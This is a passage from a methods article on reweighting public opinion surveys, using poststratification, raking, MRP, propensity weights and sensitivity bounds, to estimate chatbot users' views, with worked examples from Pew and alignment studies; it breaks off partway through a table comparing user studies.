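share of users giving answer y = (total weight of users who gave answer y) / (total weight of all users)

Measuring users' opinions directly requires a survey that asks the same people about their chatbot use and their opinions. The result reflects both the demographic makeup of users and any differences in opinion between users and non-users within the same demographic group. The other methods below infer users' opinions from people who resemble them.

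The main drawback of restricting a survey to chatbot users is a smaller sample. Pew's Wave 187 has 2,605 chatbot users, which is enough for most purposes. But Gottfried and colleagues asked only half the respondents, 2,555 people, about Claude, and the 6% who use it number about 150. The margin of error for Claude's users would be at least 8 percentage points, so only a large difference from other adults would be detectable.

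### Poststratification

*Poststratification* divides respondents into cells, such as age groups, and gives each cell its known share of the target population. If U_g is group g's share of users and S_g its share of the sample, each respondent in the group gets the weight

w_g = U_g / S_g

The estimated share of users giving answer y is then Σ_g U_g · P(y | g), the earlier mixture formula with users' shares as the weights.

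As an example using Pew's 2026 figures, suppose the four age groups, from youngest to oldest, make up about 20%, 33%, 25% and 22% of American adults. These shares are approximate, but combined with the results for each age group they reproduce Pew's published findings that 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society. (The shares used earlier for the two older groups, 24% and 23%, fit equally well.) If 20% of adults are under 30 and 66% of them use chatbots, then 13.2% of adults are chatbot users under 30. Dividing this by the total for all ages, 48.9%, shows that under-30s make up about 27% of users.

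| Age | Share of adults | Use chatbots | Share of users | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 66% | 27.0% | 1.35 |
| 30–49 | 33% | 61% | 41.2% | 1.25 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 21.5% | 0.86 |
| 65+ | 22% | 23% | 10.3% | 0.47 |

The next table applies these shares to every answer to Pew's question about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. All figures are percentages.

| Expected effect | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults | Reweighted to users |
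|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14 | 17 | 18 | 15 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Equally positive and negative | 30 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| Negative | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Not sure | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

The share expecting a negative effect rises by only about 1 point, as in the earlier estimate of the composition effect of age. The largest change is a 1.3-point fall in "not sure" answers, which a researcher looking only at the negative answers would miss.

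The estimates change so little because most answers vary only modestly with age. On a hypothetical question with larger age differences, where 70%, 55%, 35% and 20% of the four age groups said yes, the same weights would raise support from 45.3% to 51.1%. Neither calculation accounts for how users may differ from non-users in the same age group.

Age alone describes users crudely, but each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Four age groups, two sexes, three income tiers and four racial groups make 96 cells, with an average of about 53 Pew respondents in each and far fewer in some. The researcher would also need to know what share of users falls in each cell, but Pew's published tables give chatbot use for one characteristic at a time.

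### The loss of precision

Unequal weights make a survey less precise, because the result depends more heavily on some people's answers. The usual measure of what remains is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Both sums run over all respondents. If everyone has the same weight, the result is the actual number of respondents. In Pew's Wave 187, 127 people had heard nothing about AI, but after weighting their effective sample size was only 97, with a margin of error of 10 points.

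In the age example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.11, so the effective sample size is 1 / 1.11, or 90% of the original. This is as if about 4,600 people had answered instead of 5,119.

This 90% assumes that all respondents started with equal weights, which Pew's did not. A researcher with the individual answers would multiply each person's Pew weight by the new age weight and put the products into the formula. Without them, Pew's margins of error by age group (4.3, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.0 points) allow a rough check:

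margin for users = √(Σ_g (U_g × margin_g)²) ≈ 1.7 points

The same calculation with the adult shares gives 1.6 points, which is the margin Pew publishes for the whole sample.

The margin of error for the rise from 39.7% to 40.8% is smaller than 1.7 points, because both estimates come from the same respondents and share most of their sampling error. Replacing U_g in the formula with the difference between each group's share of users and its share of adults gives a margin of about 0.5 points, so the rise is probably not just noise. The usage rates are also estimates, but errors in them have little effect here. If the true rate for under-30s were 70% instead of 66%, the result would rise by another 0.1 points.

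Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to carry the uncertainty in survey data through to their final results instead of treating each percentage as exact. One way is to resample the respondents many times at random, with replacement, and repeat the whole calculation for each sample, including the usage rates. The spread of the results then reflects the error in both the survey answers and the usage rates.

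Weighting can change a survey's results far more when the survey covers many countries and a few of them have most of the users. Suppose a survey interviews 1,000 people in each of ten countries. Two of the countries have 40% and 30% of the users, and the other eight have 3.75% each. Weighting countries by their share of users reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 3,800. If 70% of people in the two dominant countries support a policy and 30% do elsewhere, support is 38% when every country counts equally and 58% when countries are weighted by their share of users.

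An effective sample size of 3,800 is still large, but 2,000 respondents in two countries now account for 70% of the weight. Any flaw in those two national samples therefore carries over almost in full to the result.

### Raking

*Raking* reweights a survey to match users on several traits without requiring the share of users who have each combination of those traits. The researcher adjusts the weights to match the users' ages, then adjusts the new weights to match their education, and repeats the two steps until the survey matches on both.

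Suppose 100 respondents include 53 people under 50, 20 of them graduates, and 47 people aged 50 or over, 15 of them graduates. Suppose also that 68% of users are under 50 and 45% are graduates. These figures are again invented.

| Step | Under 50, graduate | Under 50, other | 50+, graduate | 50+, other | Total under 50 | Total graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 33.0 | 15.0 | 32.0 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
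| Match age | 25.7 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 21.8 | 68.0 | 35.9 |
| Match education | 32.2 | 36.3 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 68.5 | 45.0 |
| Match age again | 32.0 | 36.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 68.0 | 45.0 |

Three adjustments are enough here. Each one multiplies the weights of everyone in an age group or education group by the same number, so it preserves the sample's odds ratio between age and education. If young users are unusually likely to be graduates compared with young people in the sample, raking to separate age and education totals won't reproduce that pattern.

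Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, used raking to represent American AI users. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 users in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first task was to estimate the make-up of AI users. Census data gave N(a, e), the number of adults with each combination of age and education. Pew reports adoption by age and by education separately, so Zou used raking to find a rate r(a, e) for each combination that agreed with both. The estimated number of users with each combination is then

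users(a, e) = N(a, e) × r(a, e)

Zou raked the survey to the resulting age and education totals and compared the findings with those from other weights.

| Weights | Effective sample size | Mainly use ChatGPT | Mainly use Gemini | Concerned about use of their data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,999 | 59.6% | 24.6% | 80.3% |
| AI users: age, education | about 1,800 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 80.4% |
| AI users: also industry | about 1,320 | 58.0% | 25.2% | 78.3% |
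| AI users: also inferred income and employment | about 890 | 55.5% | 27.3% | 79.5% |
| All adults | about 620 | 52.0% | 30.5% | 78.3% |

Weighting the users to resemble all adults moved these figures and Claude's share an average of 3.6 points away from Zou's preferred estimates. It also reduced the effective sample by about two-thirds. Only 72 respondents were 65 or over, so each had to count about six times to match that group's share of adults. Gemini's share rose because people who mainly use it are older on average than those who mainly use ChatGPT.

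Zou concludes that the choice of target population matters much more than the mechanics of weighting. This is well supported for the choice of chatbot, but the comparison included only one attitude, concern about data. That stayed within about 2 points under every set of weights because it hardly varies between demographic groups. Nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison measures how far each result is from Zou's preferred one. All the respondents were volunteers from one website.

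### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Poststratification works badly when cells contain few people. Multilevel regression and poststratification, or *MRP*, replaces each cell's raw result with an estimate from a statistical model.

The researcher first models each person's answer. For a yes/no question, the model might be

log-odds of yes = b + age effect + education effect + country effect

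The "multilevel" part is that the model treats the country effects, for example, as draws from a common distribution and estimates from the data how much countries typically differ. It does the same for the other characteristics. Groups with few respondents then stay close to what the model would predict for similar groups, while groups with many respondents follow their own data. A simplified version of this *partial pooling* is

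estimate = (n · ȳ / σ² + μ / τ²) / (n / σ² + 1 / τ²)

Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, ȳ is the share of them who said yes, and σ² is the variance of their answers. μ is the model's prediction for such a cell, and τ is the typical distance between a cell's true value and that prediction. Suppose 80% of a cell said yes, the prediction is 50%, σ² is 0.25 and τ is 0.1. The estimate is then 55% with 5 respondents and 79% with 500.

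The model then estimates every cell, including cells that no respondent belongs to. If N_c is the number of users in cell c and θ_c(y) is the estimated share of the cell giving answer y, the result for all users is

P_users(y) = Σ_c N_c · θ_c(y) / Σ_c N_c

For a question with several possible answers, a model that estimates the probability of each answer gives the whole distribution. The researcher needs each respondent's answers to fit the model, and also needs a count of the users in each cell. Multiplying census counts by usage rates, as Zou does, is one way to get those counts.

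*PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for polling social-media users with the help of language models, uses multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate state and national opinion. It needs MRP because its samples are too small to cover every combination of characteristics and social-media users aren't typical of the public. A chatbot developer would do the reverse, using a survey of the public to estimate the opinions of users. Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, opinion doesn't depend on who is in the sample or, for the developer, on who uses the chatbot. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability.

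A closely related method already ranks chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two anonymous models at once and choose the better one or declare a tie. Their model gives each of 28 chatbots a skill score θ, plus an adjustment u for each age, ethnic and political group. The score for the whole population is

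θ_pop = θ + (1/√3) · (Σ w_age · u_age + Σ w_ethnicity · u_ethnicity + Σ w_politics · u_politics)

where each w is a group's share of the population, from census data. The factor 1/√3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. Because the adjustments simply add up, this method needs only separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics, as raking does.

Age made the most difference to the rankings. A chatbot's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

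Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, weighted their ranking to represent the public. They released their data, so a researcher could replace the census age shares with those of chatbot users. Magistral Medium would probably do slightly better in the reweighted ranking, because users are younger than the public.

### Weighting by the probability of use

Another method gives each respondent a weight based on how likely someone like them is to be a user. It follows from Bayes' rule:

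P(x | user) = P(user | x) · P(x) / P(user)

Here x stands for a person's recorded characteristics. A sample of adults contains each combination of characteristics in proportion to P(x), so multiplying each respondent's weight by P(user | x) gives the sample the same mix of characteristics as the user base. Dividing by P(user) as well would scale every weight equally, which would not change the result.

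The researcher uses a survey that asks about AI use to fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts use from characteristics such as age, income and education. They then apply the model to the opinion survey and multiply each respondent's existing weight by their predicted probability of use. If age group is the only characteristic, the predicted probabilities are 0.66, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.23, and the estimates are the same as in the poststratification example.

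With more characteristics, the method doesn't need a table of users' make-up, and it can use exact age or income instead of broad bands. It can also help when a survey asks about use but few respondents use the product. Pew's sample has about 150 Claude users, which is too few to estimate their opinions precisely but may be enough to fit a simple model of who uses Claude. The researcher could then use that model to weight all the respondents. This makes the estimates more precise, but it assumes that Claude users think like similar people who don't use it.

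### Which method suits which survey

If a recent Pew survey asks about chatbot use, the best choice is to keep only the users, at least when the goal is to represent users of ChatGPT or of chatbots in general. Most of Pew's older questions, including those in OpinionQA, come from waves that didn't ask about chatbots. Some of the same panelists may have answered Wave 187, which did ask, and a researcher could link their answers. For the others, the researcher could use Wave 187 to predict each person's probability of use and weight their answers by it. This estimates how today's users would have answered at the time, not how they would answer now, and it assumes that they would have answered like similar adults.

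Most respondents to Wave 7 of the World Values Survey answered before ChatGPT existed, so a researcher can't simply select the ones who use it. The most important step is to weight each country by its share of the product's users, with a weight of zero for countries where the company doesn't operate. Within each country, a researcher could also rake the sample to match users' age and sex, but those figures are often unavailable. OpenAI reports each age group's share of messages rather than of users, and it infers gender from first names, so national surveys of AI use are a better source where they exist. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) suits this survey well because it can use data from many countries to improve estimates for groups with few respondents in one country.

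Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions and reporting the size of each cell. If adding education to age and country hardly changes the estimates but halves the effective sample size, weighting by age and country alone is probably better.

In many of the countries that Afrobarometer covers, chatbot users may be a small and unusual minority. Even if a round asked about chatbots, a country where 10% of people used them would provide only 120 users in a sample of 1,200. Predicted probabilities or MRP would use more of the data, but the effective sample could still be small. Suppose 5% of people are young, educated and online, with a 60% chance of using a chatbot, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Weighting 1,200 respondents by these probabilities leaves an effective sample of about 100, and the 60 young, educated, online respondents get three-quarters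 of the weight. Pooling similar countries in an MRP model would help if users in those countries hold similar opinions. Afrobarometer also doesn't interview non-citizens, so weighting can't make the sample represent them.

### People, messages and trimming

The weights so far make the survey represent users, which suits claims about what users think. A question about the typical conversation, such as how often a chatbot's answer matches the opinion of the person who asked, is better suited to a survey that represents messages. To get one, a researcher multiplies each user's weight by the number of messages they send.

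Pew records how often people use chatbots, which is enough for a rough illustration. The weekly numbers of messages in this table are invented.

| Frequency of use | Share of users | Messages a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 8% | 100 | 46.4% |
| Several times a day | 25% | 28 | 40.6% |
| About once a day | 16% | 7 | 6.5% |
| Several times a week | 20% | 4 | 4.6% |
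| Less often | 31% | 1 | 1.8% |

After reweighting, the 8% who use chatbots almost constantly have nearly half the weight, and the 31% who use them least have under 2%. The effective sample size is 29% of the number of users, or about 770 of Pew's 2,605, even before accounting for Pew's own weights.

*Trimming* limits such losses by capping the most extreme weights. Gottfried and colleagues trimmed theirs at the 1st and 99th percentiles, setting any weight beyond those points to the value at the nearer one. In the example, capping the heaviest users at 28 messages a week raises the effective sample size from 29% to 49%. But it reduces their share of the weight from 46% to 20%, so the sample no longer represents messages accurately. If the heaviest users hold unusual opinions, the trimmed estimate will be more precise but further from the truth. No cap is correct in general, so a researcher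 should report the estimate with and without trimming, because a large difference means the result depends heavily on a small number of people.

### Reweighting in alignment research

Researchers have begun to use these methods on data used to train or test AI models, though Zou's survey is the only work described here that weights people to match AI users. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied poststratification to annotators, the people who label examples for a model to learn from. The method copies an annotator's labels instead of giving them more weight.

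They tested it on 3,000 tweets with two types of simulated annotator, a tolerant type and a stricter type that called tweets offensive more readily. The two types were equally common in the population, but one training set had six labels per tweet from the tolerant type and three from the stricter type. Poststratification gives these annotators weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each label from the stricter type appears twice.

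Eckman and colleagues then measured the gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who had called it offensive. Training on the unbalanced labels widened this gap, and adding the copies narrowed it to about the level of a model trained on a balanced set. Standard accuracy, which checks only the model's yes/no prediction, barely differed among the models. A developer who measured only accuracy would therefore have missed the error in the predicted amount of disagreement.

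Except on the most ambiguous tweets, the method brought no clear improvement for hate speech, which annotators found in only about 17% of cases. The simulation also made all annotators of one type equally likely to object to a given tweet, so it can't show how well the method works when the annotators who take part differ from others of their type.

*Demographic Pluralism* compares three ways of combining group opinions into a national distribution: by estimated population share, equally, and with more weight for smaller groups. Equal weights did best across GlobalOpinionQA, by a small margin. With the language model Qwen3-14B, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human answers was 0.276 with equal weights, 0.276 with extra weight for smaller groups and 0.284 with population weights.

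This result does not justify giving groups equal weight in a real survey. A language model generated the group opinions, and its errors tended to be larger for groups with more weight. The population shares were also approximate, because the method multiplies the separate shares for characteristics such as age and religion as if those characteristics were unrelated. If the opinions and shares were accurate for every group, population weights would reproduce the national distribution exactly.

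Another approach chooses weights to fit opinions directly. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) prompted a language model to answer as many different simulated respondents, or "proxies". They then used regression to select a small set of proxies and weight them so that their combined answers matched a population's survey responses. The method doesn't need respondents' demographic profiles. In one test, it was competitive with a model trained on survey data while using less than 3% of that data. *Demographic Pluralism* compared this method with its own on new questions in 19 countries, and its own came closer to the human answers with all four language models tested. To apply Wang and colleagues' method to a chatbot's users, a developer would first need survey answers from some of those users.

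## When does reweighting fail?

Except for keeping only the known users, every method in the previous section assumes that within a cell, such as graduates under 30, people who use a chatbot hold the same mix of opinions as people who don't. A survey that never asked about chatbots can't test this assumption, and without the assumption, its answers barely narrow down what users might think.

### What the data guarantee

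Let m be the share of a cell that agrees with some statement and f the share of the cell that uses chatbots. Let u be the share of users who agree and n the share of non-users who do. Then

m = f · u + (1 − f) · n

The opinion survey supplies m and the usage figures supply f, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Solving for the users gives

u = (m − (1 − f) · n) / f

The non-users' share n must lie between 0 and 1. If no non-users agree, u is m / f, and if all of them agree, u is (m − 1 + f) / f. Since u must also lie between 0 and 1, the limits are

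max(0, (m − 1 + f) / f) ≤ u ≤ min(1, m / f)

Suppose 40% of a cell agree and 49% are users. Out of every 100 people, the 40 who agree could all be among the 51 non-users or all be among the 49 users, so agreement among users could be anywhere from 0 to 82%. If 90% of the cell are users, at most 10 of the 40 who agree can be non-users. Between 30 and 40 of the 90 users must then agree, or 33% to 44%.

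The limits on disagreement are just as loose. In the first case, users could be unanimous (a variance of 0) or split evenly (0.25, the highest variance a yes/no question allows). In the second case, the variance must be between 0.22 and 0.25.

Dividing people into more cells helps only a little. In the earlier example from Pew's 2026 survey, weighting by age put the share of users who expect AI to harm society at 40.8%. Without the assumption, the figures for all adults are consistent with any share from 0 to 81%, and the figures for four age groups are consistent with any share from 6% to 76%. For users of Claude, who make up about 6% of American adults, the overall figures are consistent with any share from 0 to 100%.

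Nobody expects the truth to lie at these extremes. But the precision of an estimate like 40.8% comes almost entirely from the assumption.

### How much bias do demographic weights remove?

Survey researchers have tested a similar assumption on people who volunteer for online polls. They weight the volunteers to resemble the adult population, then compare the results with benchmarks from more reliable sources, such as large government surveys. A chatbot developer does the reverse, weighting a sample of all adults to resemble a self-selected group of users. Both need the people in a cell to be alike whether or not they belong to the self-selected group.

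Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used 24 benchmarks on subjects from voting to smoking, and more than 30,000 interviews from three companies' online panels. One set of weights used age, sex, race, education and region. The other also used party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians.

| Weights | Average error |
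|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Demographics | about 7.6 points |
| Demographics and politics, by raking | 6.3 points |
| Demographics and politics, by the best method tested | 6.0 points |

Demographic weights removed only about a tenth of the error, and the best method removed about 30%. Larger samples barely reduced the error. When the researchers raked on both sets of variables, going from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents made the estimates more precise, cutting the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points.

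Weighting made the results on personal finances worse. The volunteers were poorer than the public but better educated. Giving less weight to highly educated respondents corrected the education figures, but it also gave less weight to people with higher incomes, so the weighted sample looked even poorer. Weighting a survey to match chatbot users on one characteristic could likewise make it match them less well on another.

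The error varied widely between questions. Estimates for half of the benchmarks were off by less than 4 points before any weighting, while the share who said they had voted in 2014 was 32 points too high. Most of the benchmarks concern behaviour or circumstances, because government surveys rarely cover values. The 6-point average is therefore a reason for caution about the method, but only a loose guide to the error for a question about religion or democracy.

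Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test with 28 benchmarks and nearly 30,000 respondents. After all the samples were weighted the same way, three samples of volunteers had an average error of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for three panels that recruited people at random. Among volunteers aged 18 to 29, the average error was 11.2 points on the 25 benchmarks available by age.

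Some of this error came from inaccurate answers and had little to do with who volunteered. About 8% of the volunteers, and 15% of those under 30, answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions. Pew Research Center concluded that many of them were making little or no effort to answer truthfully. The 5.8 points therefore probably overstate the effect of selection alone. Sen and Lahiri point out in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* that methods for correcting selection are appropriate only if the answers are accurate.

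Reweighting can also leave errors in panels recruited at random. All three random panels, including the one behind Pew's figures on chatbot use, overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though their weights already accounted for voter registration and volunteering.

Weighting gave more encouraging results for users of a single online product, Twitter. Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026), in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, asked 949 Twitter users and 2,001 randomly selected people the same questions in 2022. The Twitter users were younger, poorer, better educated and more liberal. Weighting them by demographics, political ideology, and technological and psychological characteristics reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 attitudes. If "reconciled" means no statistically significant difference remained,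 the study could have missed gaps of up to about 4 points, because its final analysis included only 822 Twitter users. Still, this is good evidence that weighting can work when it includes more than demographics.

### Which extra variables help?

Suppose a researcher leaves some characteristic out of the weights. The error this causes within a cell is

(share of users with the characteristic − share of the whole cell with it) × (difference in opinion between people with and without it)

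Both factors have to be large for the error to matter. Suppose half the people in a cell are enthusiastic about new technology. Of the enthusiasts, 70% use chatbots and 55% support some policy. Of the others, 28% use chatbots and 25% support the policy. Overall, 49% of the cell are users and 40% support the policy. But enthusiasts make up 71% of the users, so support among users is 46%, an error of 6 points. Adding enthusiasm to the weights would correct this error if users and non-users with the same level of enthusiasm support the policy at the same rate.

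Adding region to the weights would change nothing if people in every region used chatbots at the same rate, however much the regions disagreed about the policy. Adding a variable that predicts chatbot use but not opinion wouldn't help either, and it would make the weights more uneven and the estimate less precise.

The political variables that Mercer and colleagues added met both conditions for some questions. Registered voters were overrepresented among the volunteers by 19 points, and they are more likely to vote. Demographic weights reduced the average error of 22.3 points on the political engagement benchmarks by only 2.9 points, while weights that included the political variables reduced it by 11.7 points. Adding the political variables also lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) from 51% to 46%, whereas demographic weights had hardly affected partisan attitudes.

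*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of methods for election polls, similarly concludes that weighting alone doesn't remove all the bias from samples of volunteers, but that strong predictors can account for most of the selection.

Selection is hardest to correct when the opinion being measured affects who takes part. *Modern Polling* uses support for Donald Trump as an example. If Trump's supporters are less willing to answer polls than demographically similar people, demographic weights can't correct the undercount. Distrust of AI companies could cause the same problem in samples of chatbot users, since it gives people of any age or education a reason not to use chatbots.

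For chatbot users, weighting on political interest, time spent online and trust in technology would probably help more than adding another demographic variable. Companies' usage figures don't include these characteristics, so a researcher would need a survey that asks about both them and chatbot use. The opinion survey would also have to measure them, and older ones often don't.

### Groups that are missing from the survey

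If nobody from a group is in the sample, calculating its poststratification weight would mean dividing by zero. When Williams and colleagues tested models trained on text from different demographic groups, they had to leave out the model for teenagers because the World Values Survey data didn't represent that group.

When a survey leaves out a group of users, the range of possible figures for all users is as wide as that group's share of users. Suppose 58% of the users a survey covers say yes, but it leaves out the 10% of users who are under 18. The figure for all users is 52% if none of the minors agree and 62% if all of them do. If the survey instead leaves out 30% of users because it doesn't cover their countries, the range is 41% to 71%.

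Researchers can narrow the range of possible estimates by assuming that missing people resemble the nearest available group, for example that 16-year-olds think like 18-year-olds. A multilevel model relies on this kind of assumption whenever it estimates a cell without respondents. The assumption may be reasonable for neighbouring ages, but for a country with no survey, the choice of neighbour could determine the estimate.

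Missing language groups are harder to notice because other people from the same demographic group appear in the data. Pew's figure for chatbot use among Asian adults covers only English speakers. A researcher who gives Asian respondents more weight because 70% of them use chatbots increases the influence of English speakers but still leaves out people who speak only Vietnamese or Mandarin. The World Values Survey can also miss people whose language is spoken by less than 15% of their country's population.

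### User figures published as separate totals

In the earlier raking example, 68% of users were under 50 and 45% were graduates. Given those totals, graduates under 50 could make up anywhere from 13% (0.68 + 0.45 − 1) to 45% of users. Raking gave 32% because it preserved the survey's relationship between age and education.

The separate totals for age and education are enough to calculate users' support for a policy if being young and being a graduate each add a fixed amount to it, but not if the effect of one depends on the other. For example, if 80% of young graduates and 40% of everyone else support the policy, support among users is 45% when young graduates are 13% of users, 53% when they are 32%, and 58% when they are 45%.

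The usage rates in Zou's weights covered age and education, but not income or employment. To estimate users' incomes, Zou had to assume that richer and poorer people of the same age and education are equally likely to use AI. Zou called this assumption strong and impossible to test with the available data, and didn't use the resulting weights for the main findings. Those weights moved four key estimates by an average of 1.6 points, about twice as much as adding industry did, for which usage rates were available.

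A company could largely solve this problem by publishing a table of users by age, sex and country together, with small cells merged to protect privacy.

### User profiles that change faster than surveys

Weights that are correct when a researcher calculates them can be wrong a year later. On the hypothetical question from the previous section, 70%, 55%, 35% and 20% of the four age groups said yes, from youngest to oldest. If those opinions stay the same, weighting the answers by Pew's 2023 rates of ChatGPT use puts support among users at 55.2%, while the 2026 rates put it at 51.6%. Support among all adults is 45.3%, so the 2023 rates give a composition effect of 9.9 points instead of 6.3.

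Differences between users and non-users within a cell can also change. The first people in an age group to try a chatbot may be keener on technology than those who join later, so a difference measured in 2023 may not hold in 2026. Zou describes usage patterns as a snapshot of a moving distribution and recommends tracking them over time. Weights can also go out of date, so they should be labelled with the date of the user figures they are based on.

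### Questions that people understand differently

Weighting assumes that the same answer means the same thing from everyone. *Demographic Pluralism* discusses a survey question about how big a problem air pollution is "in our country." People in Argentina and Pakistan who answer differently may not disagree, because they are describing the air in different countries. If a developer pools their answers, weighted by each country's share of users, the result mixes differences of opinion with differences in pollution.

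People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. Suppose two countries are equally divided, but people with strong views choose 1 or 10 in the first and 3 or 8 in the second. The average is 5.5 in both, but the variance is 20.25 in the first and 6.25 in the second. If the survey population is an equal mix of the two countries and 90% of users come from the first, the variance is 13.25 for the survey population and 18.85 for users. Users would appear more polarised only because more of them come from a country where people choose extreme numbers.

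Reweighting can't detect either problem. A researcher can at least report each country's results separately and avoid comparing levels of disagreement between countries on questions about local conditions.

### Simulated groups and equal weights

In *Demographic Pluralism*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at Amazon, giving simulated groups equal weight came slightly closer to real survey answers than weighting them by population (see the previous section). This held for all four language models in the test, which covered 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions and 131 countries. The result could give the impression that correct weights don't matter.

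On a subset of health and environment questions, one model did no better with equal weights. Simulating several viewpoints in each group mattered far more than the weights. In a separate test, simulating several viewpoints reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.31 to 0.21, while switching to equal weights never lowered it by more than 0.008.

Groups with more weight tended to have larger errors, which the researchers offer as a partial explanation, but the tendency was weak. It was clearest in poorer countries, where the most heavily weighted third of groups had 14% more error than the least heavily weighted third. In richer countries the difference was 2%. The researchers also measured each group's error against the answers of its whole country, so a perfect simulation of a group that disagreed with the rest of its country would count as inaccurate.

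Equal weights can be more accurate than population weights when the estimates for large groups are wrong. Suppose one group makes up 80% of a country, and 70% of that group supports a policy, compared with 20% of everyone else. National support is then 60%. If a model estimates the large group's support at 90% and the small group's correctly at 20%, population weights give 76% and equal weights give 55%. Equal weights are closer only because they reduce the influence of the bad estimate. With accurate estimates for both groups, population weights give 60% and equal weights give 45%.

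The experiment's population shares were also only approximate, so the result doesn't show that a researcher with real answers and accurate user shares should ignore those shares. The researchers caution that equal weighting isn't "a universal fairness rule."

Another of their tests is more relevant to chatbot users. The researchers could reconstruct real answers from surveys for 79% of the simulated groups. The simulated answers were an average distance of 0.27 from the real ones, compared with 0.21 for whole countries. Small groups have few real respondents, which accounts for some of the difference, but errors in different groups probably also cancel out in a national average. Changing the weights to represent users could make these errors cancel less, so a good match with a country doesn't guarantee a good match with its users.

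### Sensitivity ranges and checks against known users

A researcher who can't verify the assumption can show how much depends on it. Let d be the difference in agreement between users and non-users in a cell. Substituting n = u − d into the first equation gives

u = m + (1 − f) · d

Demographic weighting sets d to zero. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the estimate with other values of d. The table shows this analysis for the share of American chatbot users who expect AI to have a negative effect on society, using the same d for every age group.

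| Users minus non-users of the same age | Estimate for all users |
|---|---|
| −20 points | 31.7% |
| −10 points | 36.2% |
| 0 | 40.8% |
| +10 points | 45.4% |

Among all adults, 39.7% expected a negative effect. If users were just 2.5 points less likely than non-users of the same age to expect one, they would no longer appear more pessimistic. Frequent users are much more favourable to AI, so the true difference is probably larger, which would mean that demographic weighting gets the direction of the gap wrong.

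An analysis of polarisation should let d vary between groups and include values with opposite signs for opposing groups. Opposite differences can change polarisation without changing the average, as in the earlier example of Democratic and Republican users.

A survey that asks about chatbot use can help determine which values of d are realistic. The researcher predicts users' answers from the whole sample, using only demographic weights, then compares the prediction with the known users' answers. Pew's Wave 187, which includes 2,605 chatbot users, would allow this comparison. If the prediction were that 40.8% of users expect a negative effect, but only 33% of the known users did, d would be about −17 points. Repeating the check on many questions would show how large the differences usually are and which topics have the largest ones.

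The researcher could then apply the typical range to similar questions from surveys that didn't ask about chatbots. A range based on questions about family life wouldn't suit questions about technology companies. The check also doesn't cover minors or unsurveyed countries, so the researcher has to add their possible effect to the range separately.

Sometimes the range is too wide to support an estimate. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to present any view that at least 35% of its users hold. If differences from −20 to +10 points are all plausible, the developer can't tell from the table whether to include the view that AI will harm society. The range is also too wide when a product has few users and no survey identifies them, or when a large share of its users live in countries without usable data. The developer can still publish the result for adults, labelled as such, and give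 only the range for users.

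## Is it better to ask users directly?

Asking users directly avoids having to assume that people who use a chatbot think like similar people who don't, which caused most of the trouble with reweighting. But the users who answer have to resemble the users who don't, and researchers can compare users with the general population only if both groups get the same questions. None of the large studies so far meets both conditions. The largest reached more than 80,000 Claude users but asked them only about AI.

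### Users, or people asked about chatbots?

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the oldest of the five studies compared here, people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in five countries for Meta, then built Community Alignment, a large data set of ratings. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with Claude users, and Anthropic later published the Public Record (2026), a survey of the American public.

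| Study | Recruitment | Countries and languages | People | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Paid volunteers from the website Prolific, 2023 | Born in 75 countries; English only | 1,500 | Rate answers in live conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | National samples from the polling company YouGov | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India; five languages | 15,000 | Choose among four answers to everyday prompts |
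| OpenAI | People who could read English | 19 countries; explanations in any language | About 1,000 | Rank four answers to sensitive prompts |
| Anthropic, interviews | Everyone with a Claude.ai account, 2025 | 159 countries; 70 languages | 80,508 | Talk to an AI interviewer about hopes and fears for AI |
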